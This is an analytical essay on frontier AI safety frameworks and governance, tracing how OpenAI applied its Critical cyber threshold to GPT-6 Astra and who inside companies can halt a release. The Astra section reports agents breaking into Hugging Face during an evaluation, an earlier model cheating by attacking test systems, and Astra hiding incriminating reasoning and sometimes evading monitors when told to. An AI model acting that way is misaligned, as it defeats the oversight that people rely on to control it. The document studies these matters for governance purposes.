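The Seoul signatories promised to set risk thresholds and to stop if they could not keep a model below them, but they left most of the detail to each company's frontier safety framework. There, the company has to turn a general worry, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, into a test that staff can run and a rule for what they do with the result.

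METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, proposed policies of this kind in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. All twelve cover accountability, future updates and safeguards for release. Fewer cover the harder decisions: nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so the counts don't measure how strict the policies are.

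Most of the frameworks follow a similar sequence. The company chooses which risks to track, sets thresholds, tests its models and decides whether a model has reached a threshold. If it has, the company applies safeguards, judges the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model. It tests again when the model or its use changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because in 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of it to a real model.

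### Choosing the risks

OpenAI tracks a risk if it can identify a plausible route from a model to severe harm and can measure the capability involved. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with older tools, such as those of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, three categories met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up the research that produces better models.

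Criteria like these exclude many risks. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. A year later, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California law and the EU code. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. So even after a company drops a risk from its own list, a regulator can still make it address that risk in another document.

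Other companies list different risks. According to METR, Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Cohere lists malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which are serious harms but mostly not the catastrophes that the Seoul text was written to address.

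### Writing the thresholds

A threshold usually describes a person and a task. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and also requires them during development if the model reaches Critical.

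The same risk label can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft also has a "critical" level for these weapons, which a model reaches if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known threat. OpenAI would rate a model with roughly that ability as High. Two companies could therefore apply their own policies correctly to the same test result and report different risk levels, one critical and the other high.

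Companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, but Meta asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so its threshold could become harder to reach as rival models improve. For example, if three competitors already offer the same dangerous help, Meta's model offers nothing unique, even though the danger has grown.

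### Testing and deciding

A test shows what a model can do only if the testers try hard enough to draw out its abilities. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be able to provide detailed information about them. OpenAI therefore tests versions that rarely refuse, on the highest settings and with the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better methods.

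OpenAI's framework uses two kinds of test. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. "Deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and include expert attacks and laboratory studies. The framework also applies to some systems that OpenAI never releases, including AI agents that substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI may test a model partway through development if it forecasts a severe risk before release.

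OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the results and uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than relying on the score alone. It can find that the model has reached the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. This discretion is useful because a model may score well because the answers were in its training data, or it may do something alarming that no benchmark covers. But it also means that an outsider who obtained the scores could not prove that OpenAI had made the wrong decision.

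### Applying safeguards and judging what remains

OpenAI plans both for malicious users who direct a model to cause severe harm and for models that cause it themselves. For each case, staff list the plausible routes to harm, choose safeguards, and decide how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. The Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and sends a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

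"Sufficiently" is the weakest word in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, rates the 2025 version above its predecessor but objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair because two careful people could look at the same safeguards and disagree about whether they are sufficient. A capability threshold is more definite, since it at least describes something that a model can or cannot do.

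OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to lower its requirements quietly, but one careless company can still affect the standards of the others.

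After release, OpenAI repeats the process if an update is more capable than expected or if the company changes how people can use the model, for example by letting customers retrain it.

### Seven companies compared

The table uses the policy versions that METR compared in December 2025. The last column shows whether each policy gives conditions for halting deployment, development or both.

| Company | How it defines thresholds | When it tests | Risks inside the company | Halting conditions |
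|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | Capabilities, each tied to required safeguards | Sets timing or frequency | Automated AI research | Both |
| OpenAI (version 2) | High and Critical capabilities | Before covered deployments, and during development if forecasts justify it | AI self-improvement; safeguards for large internal deployments at High cyber capability | Both |
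| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm | Sets timing or frequency | Automated AI research; misalignment | Both |
| Meta | How far a model uniquely enables a threat scenario | Sets timing or frequency | None among its listed risks | Both |
| Microsoft | Four levels, described in words | Sets timing or frequency | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Both |
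| Amazon | Capabilities that could cause severe public safety risks | Sets timing or frequency | Automated AI research | Deployment only |
| xAI | Mostly benchmark scores | No timing or frequency | Loss of control | Deployment only |

xAI's policy is the hardest to place. Numerical thresholds should be the easiest kind to check, and xAI relies on them more than almost anyone else. But it describes them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and a company that may use a threshold may also ignore it.

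The decision rules also differ in what they require. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Amazon says its development team will apply "appropriate safeguards" to a model that crosses a threshold, but does not require them to stop training it. This difference matters for internal use because employees can work with a powerful model for months before customers see it.

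Anthropic has since moved away from the approach in the table. Under version 2.2, a capability such as significantly helping someone with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon of mass destruction triggered a defined set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, centres instead on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, with procedures for external review. Its notes on AI Safety Levels, the graded standards of protection in earlier versions, appear only in an appendix. The February rewrite also removed Anthropic's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Regular risk reports could well give readers more information than a threshold does, but they also make a breach harder to identify, because readers have to judge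 an argument about risk instead of comparing the company's conduct with a threshold.

Frequent revision adds to the difficulty. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 followed six weeks later, on 8 July. Anthropic publishes earlier versions and marked-up changes, so critics can at least see which rule applied on a given date.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches a threshold

In 2026, OpenAI's own tests put the model GPT-6 Astra above the Critical threshold for cybersecurity that the company had already published. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

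In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

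On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra workloads were still on hold, along with its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

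OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that no model had received the Critical rating before. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept attack. Only a group of testers initially had access for such work.

**Evidence for the rating.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it escaped a hardened browser's protective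 sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

These attacks are impressive, but they do not settle whether Astra met the definition, which requires "many" systems. OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system in its expert tests. It judged the evidence as a whole and chose the more cautious rating. The same wording would have let a company in a hurry decide that two systems were not "many" and choose a less cautious rating.

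In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate alone can't establish that the risk is low, because people can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has classifiers and account monitoring behind the model's own refusals. *Path to Astra* gives no pass mark, so a reader cannot tell whether 80% would also have been enough.

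To test for a repeat of the July attack, OpenAI also gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

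OpenAI relies partly on software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and this safeguard became weaker with Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway because it judged the safeguards sufficient as a whole, though another company could have decided to wait given the same results.

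| Step | Fixed before August 2026 | Judged at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Cybersecurity as a tracked category | Nothing new |
| Set the threshold | The definition of Critical | What counts as "many" systems |
| Test | Automated tests before release, with deeper ones on request | A new benchmark; which systems the experts would attack |
| Decide whether Astra reached it | The group that reviews results and the leaders who decide | "Cannot rule out" on 7 August; reached on 1 September |
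| Apply safeguards | A duty to have them during development | What the safeguards were and which work to pause |
| Judge the remaining risk | The phrase "sufficiently minimize" | Whether Astra's safeguards met it |
| Decide on release | Release only with sufficient safeguards | Restricted access to advanced cyber work |
| Test again | A duty to reassess after significant changes | Which later changes were significant |

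### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never announced a complete halt, and some Astra training continued throughout August in environments that met the new requirements.

OpenAI can defend this fairly easily. On 7 August a Critical rating was only a possibility, and the company set out stricter controls that same day. The rule requires OpenAI to have "specified" safeguards, which is less demanding than having built and tested them. By the time the company declared that the level had been reached, it could say that the safeguards were in place.

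The defence is less convincing on preparation. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that models "forecasted to reach" Critical also need additional safeguards during development, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still promising a revision. It therefore worked out what a Critical standard required when it already had a model that might be Critical and a launch was approaching, which is a poor time to decide how much safety is enough. The published facts don't prove that OpenAI broke the halt rule, but the rule was so loose that a breach would have been very difficult to prove.

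Because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it extended monitoring from training and evaluation runs to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The threshold does not fully explain OpenAI's two-week training pause. One OpenAI post attributes the pause mainly to the Hugging Face attack, and another attributes it to both the attack and the possibility that Astra had reached the threshold, which makes their effects hard to separate.

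More rules followed after the release. On 29 September, OpenAI outlined practices for reinforcement learning, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling them an "aspirational north star" and saying it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It also used tools to monitor all internal deployments and held that frontier training should have no live internet access. These requirements are more concrete than much of the 2025 text and resulted from an incident and a difficult launch.

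### Chinese developers

None of the twelve policies that METR compared came from a Chinese developer, although Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. Chinese companies have made broader pledges at home. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed in December 2024 through the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. The signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to assess the safety of models before making them public, to keep testing them throughout their life cycle, and to set up ways of managing vulnerabilities and other risks.

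A July 2025 update added a pledge to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields" more closely, and five more companies signed. The pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote cover testing adequately, but they set no capability threshold and don't commit a company to stop if a test produces a particular result. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing the evaluations, so the pledges may have led to testing that outsiders cannot see.

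The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is much closer to the Western policies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published it in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt. It sets two kinds of threshold. Developers would strengthen protection and oversight before continuing work on a model that approaches a "yellow line", and could limit further development or release of one that crosses a "red line". One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents. Developers would predict capabilities before training, test models before release and monitor them afterwards.

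The template framework covers nearly every step in OpenAI's framework, and its early-warning threshold is useful because it gives a company time to prepare safeguards. Its biological tests include two public benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which others can easily repeat but which measure something narrower than the ability to produce a weapon. The template doesn't bind a developer until that developer adopts it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to maintain such policies and to test for catastrophic risks. Existing Chinese rules require security assessments before many public releases, but these mostly target content and ordinary security problems.

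### Should companies set their own thresholds?

In all of these frameworks, the company sets the threshold, measures the model and interprets the result. A company that wants to release a product could skew any of these steps to justify the release. Developers can reply that no external numerical threshold exists for them to use, and that setting one too early would produce a bad rule.

Astra gives this reply some support. If a regulator had set a pass mark on ExploitBench in 2025, Astra's perfect score would have exceeded it without showing whether the model could find new flaws or had merely seen old ones. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations identifies models that deserve scrutiny, but it does not measure whether a particular model can break into a browser.

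In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports shared thresholds of this kind, partly because the company makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards.

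The proposal is far from usable. It does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

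Companies are right that nobody has a good external threshold for catastrophic risk, which is why they set their own. That doesn't explain why only they should measure a model against the threshold and interpret the result, since an outside tester can apply a company's own definition. Some outsiders already assess comparable risks. Zhang and colleagues report that a Chinese government-affiliated institute tested 15 code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk. China also has numerical test standards for generative AI, mostly for content and service problems, where regulators can more easily agree on what to count.

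Companies could also publish more of the numbers they already have. OpenAI's framework provides for indicative scores on its automated tests and effectiveness thresholds for its safeguards. If OpenAI published both before finishing a model, critics could compare the results with a standard it chose before knowing them. Some details would help attackers, but a pass mark reveals much less than the test questions.

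So far, the law lets companies decide where to set their thresholds. Signatories to the EU code must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds and to comply with it. This makes a company's promise a legal duty, which makes the promise more credible but also gives the company a reason to word it loosely.

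## Who inside a company can stop or delay a model?

OpenAI's framework lets the company release a dangerous model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a release can depend on who judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The researchers who built the model may want to release it immediately, the staff who tested it may want another month, and the chief executive may already have promised it to customers. The company's structure determines who decides when they disagree.

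### The three lines model

Most listed companies assign responsibility for risk using the three lines model, maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) works out who would fill each line at an AI company.

The first line is the people who build and sell the product and manage its risks as they do so. At an AI company, these are research leads, product managers and, above them, the chief technology or scientific officer. They run the tests and build the safeguards. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who give the first line expert help and challenge its work. A chief risk officer would be accountable for the second line. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors instead of the chief executive.

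The board can replace the chief executive, but its outside directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise. Internal audit gives them a second source of information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explained that the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. For example, the risk officer might report that a model is well below the company's threshold for biological weapons, and internal audit might add that the testers never tried a version with its refusals removed.

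None of this gives anyone a veto over a release. An internal auditor who finds a serious flaw can only report it, and the release goes ahead unless an executive or the board intervenes. The company has to decide separately who may stop or delay a release and who may overrule that person.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the three lines of defence model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is more evidence for internal audit on its own, though one study he cites surveyed only 37 heads of internal audit, at multinationals in Germany, and measured risk as managers perceived it. Critics of the model point out that companies have often rewarded first-line staff for profit over caution, and that second-line staff may be too close to first-line staff, or know too little, to challenge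 them. The knowledge gap is probably worse at an AI developer, where few people outside the research teams understand the tests.

Frontier developers had mostly not adopted this governance model by 2024. Schuett concluded from public information that they did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, though he allowed that they might have these without publicising them. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet did have internal audit teams, but he thought those teams often neglected the harm AI could do to society, as opposed to the company.

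An internal audit team could check a developer's safety framework by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. It would look for cases in which managers judged safeguards adequate because a pause would have been expensive. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Governance audits cover release gates, escalation and "override controls", the rules on who may set aside an objection. Gomez and colleagues rate these audits as the cheapest and least disruptive kind, because auditors already have methods that need few specialised tools and the audits don't directly constrain technical systems. The findings also stay valid for longer, since governance structures change infrequently. But the paper also cites a figure of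 one major model release about every 110 days, so a company that audited its release process once a year would usually release three models between audits.

OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thought internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He considered such a delay good for society and possibly for OpenAI. But he warned that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

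### The White House Accord

Six companies have now agreed to build much of this structure. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary text. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and gives the rest of the accord's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

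The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording at length. Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
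2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls, receives reports from the teams running them and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

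The first layer is the first line of Schuett's model, and the board committee would get the two separate streams of information that he recommends. The internal team is harder to place because it resembles internal audit, but the companies did not promise to make it independent of the people who build the models. They also made it responsible for ensuring that "any issues are remediated". Internal auditors normally leave repairs to management, because an auditor who fixes a fault must later judge their own work.

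The signatories did not agree to delay a release for any of this. The committee must make sure that the company fixes problems, but a company could release a model on schedule, repair it a month later and still comply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the committee is meant to keep safety from remaining a purely technical matter within engineering. That is a real change for a company whose directors never saw test results before, but each company decides whether its directors have the power to act on those results.

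Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. A Reuters report carried by CNA (2026) quoted the White House statement on what they agreed.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
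| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place; "aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The board committee is the only one of the four layers that could overrule a chief executive, but its deadline is the least firm. The companies "agreed" to hire auditors and "committed" to minimum standards, but each only "will aim to" have its committee meet. The auditors may also start work a month before the standards exist. Some missed deadlines will be easy to identify, such as the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor, but the Accord sets no penalty for missing them.

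### Anthropic

Anthropic has disclosed a good deal about its structure because it plans to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a listing, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Sharma (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the filing shows who can pause a release, and told investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

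Management makes the first decision. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, Anthropic committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving decisions to train or deploy a model. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's seven founders, took the post in October 2024. A founder has the standing to refuse a product team, but a long delay could also cost Kaplan a lot of money. He held about 242 million shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

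Anthropic's current policy lets managers stop a model in more situations than it requires them to. The company clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

Anthropic's board, which sits above management, has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, identified the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is a founder, so Anthropic already has something close to the committee the Accord describes.

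Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The trust cannot block a release, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly either. Its power comes from a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

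That majority depends on a director the trust cannot choose alone. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

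If the trust's three directors want to delay a release and the three elected by shareholders do not, the seventh director decides. If the seventh sides with management, the trust can't replace that director unless the founders' committee agrees. The Standard reports that because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, which can limit the trust's formal control of the board. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister.

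The founders vote through a single share that carries 50.1% of the voting power on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them could decide if a simple majority is enough. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the support of employees, who hold a class of shares with votes on special matters. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that this arrangement starts to end only after the founders' voting company has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, and that a 450-day transition then follows.

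The founders' control could prevent a delay, but it could also protect one, because public investors who wanted faster releases could not outvote them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' returns, and it has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for that reason. A cautious founder would therefore have unusual freedom to hold back a model, while a trustee who disagreed with the founders would have to work slowly through the board.

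### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, leadership may reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board may then reverse it.

The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have grown since the company set it up in 2024. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The new structure had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under its terms, the committee belongs to the foundation and can order safety measures, including halting a release. On safety and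 security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

The committee can stop a model without first changing the board, so its power is more direct than that of Anthropic's trust. But it has a different weakness, because if it halted a release and asked the foundation for support, it would mostly be asking the people who oversee the company's commercial plans. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the foundation's board and attends the company's board only as an observer. Most of the foundation's other directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board after the restructuring.

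### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

These three companies have published much less about who decides. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows the general release of a model that has reached a threshold only after a suitable governance body accepts the case that the model is safe. It doesn't assign the final decision to a particular person. The Responsibility and Safety Council may take part, though Schuett described it as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles. Google owns Google DeepMind, so Google's executives can presumably overrule it.

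Meta's 2025 framework leaves the release decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI's 2025 framework describes plans to give each risk an owner and lists shutting down a system among its possible responses to an imminent threat, but it doesn't set out who approves a release or who could overrule that person.

Stock-market filings show that Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of the shareholder votes at Meta, and that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half at Alphabet, which gives them control of the boards. Under stock-exchange rules, an "independent" director is broadly one without a job at the company or significant business ties to it, but such a director can still owe the seat to the chief executive. If Meta's board committee ordered a delay that Zuckerberg opposed, he could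 use his votes to replace its members.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule them | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Management, including the Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2025 policy | The board | The trust elects three of seven directors alone; founders dominate the vote for three and have a say over the seventh |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated person | The Safety and Security Committee; the board | The OpenAI Foundation |
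| Google DeepMind | A governance body | Presumably Google's executives; Alphabet's board | Shareholders, with just over half the votes held by Page and Brin |
| Meta | A leadership team | The chief executive; the board | Zuckerberg, through his majority of votes |
| xAI | Not specified in its 2025 framework | Not specified; SpaceX is the parent company | SpaceX's shareholders |

### Staff who raise concerns

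All of these arrangements depend on bad news reaching someone who can act on it. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. He suggests internal audit could take such reports, since it is independent of the research lead and the engineer wouldn't have to send dangerous technical details outside the company. He acknowledges that internal audit doesn't usually handle such reports.

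In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them from retaliation. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route is useful because it has become harder to tell a breach from a bad decision. The company has removed its pledge to pause when safeguards are inadequate, so an employee could believe that a release is dangerous but be unable to point to a rule it breaks.

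OpenAI has a worse history here. Until May 2024 it asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports and later published a policy on raising concerns. Its 2025 framework lets any employee report a suspected violation through that policy and commits the company to investigate.

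California's Senate Bill 53 turns some of this into law. Large frontier developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, give those who use it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers may not retaliate against employees who report. But these protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who labels data, or a product engineer who sees something alarming, would have to rely on more general whistleblower law.

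Filing a report also doesn't pause a launch, so an employee who objects two weeks beforehand might get the first monthly update after customers have the model.

### One release, from test to launch

Suppose a developer has all the safeguards described above: a risk team, internal audit, an independent board committee and a policy on raising concerns. Three weeks before a planned launch, an evaluator finds that the model gives a novice workable help with a dangerous pathogen, which exceeds the company's threshold, and says the launch should wait.

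1. The research lead can override the evaluator by calling the result a fluke and ordering a new test. This may be perfectly reasonable, since some results are flukes. But Schuett notes that developers often test their own models and may play down worrying results without realising it. The evaluator's objection is safer if the results go to the risk team at the same time as to the research lead.

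2. The risk team sees both tests, believes the first one and recommends a delay. The chief executive can reject the recommendation by deciding that the safeguards are sufficient. In most companies this takes one meeting, and nobody outside learns that it happened.

3. The product team can avoid the chief executive's "no" even when the chief executive agrees to wait. It can propose a "limited preview" for a few thousand customers, or use inside the company only, and argue that neither counts as a release.

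4. Internal audit discovers that the second test used weaker prompts than the first. It has no power to stop the launch, so it tells the board committee. Managers can't formally override an audit finding, but they can dispute it, and a two-week argument about methods would take up most of the time left.

5. The board committee can order a delay if its charter allows it, and then only if it meets in time. A committee that meets once a quarter has less than a one-in-four chance of a scheduled meeting in any given three-week period (21 days out of about 91). If the committee can only advise, the full board can override it by doing nothing.

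6. Whoever elects the directors can override the board. Replacing directors usually takes longer than three weeks, but the directors know who can do it when they vote.

7. Employees and investors can override a board that has every formal power it needs. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute wasn't about a particular release, and many details remain private, but any director considering a costly delay will remember it.

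A company could make objections harder to override without giving anyone an absolute veto. It could require a chief executive who rejects the risk team's advice to explain why in writing to the board committee and to wait a fixed number of days before launching. The chief executive could still release the model, but the committee would know about the disagreement in time to act.

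## How do companies detect, escalate and report incidents?

In a company's incident process, someone notices the incident (detection) and judges how serious it is (triage). Staff stop it from getting worse (containment) and tell people with more authority (escalation). The company then notifies anyone affected, and sometimes a government. It publishes an account of the incident and corrects that account when it learns more.

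The Hiroshima Code addresses detection, containment and reporting, but only in weak terms. The Seoul commitments on roles and thresholds help a little with escalation and containment. Neither text covers triage, notice to victims or correction, so a company can follow both and still have no rule for deciding which alerts need an executive's immediate attention.

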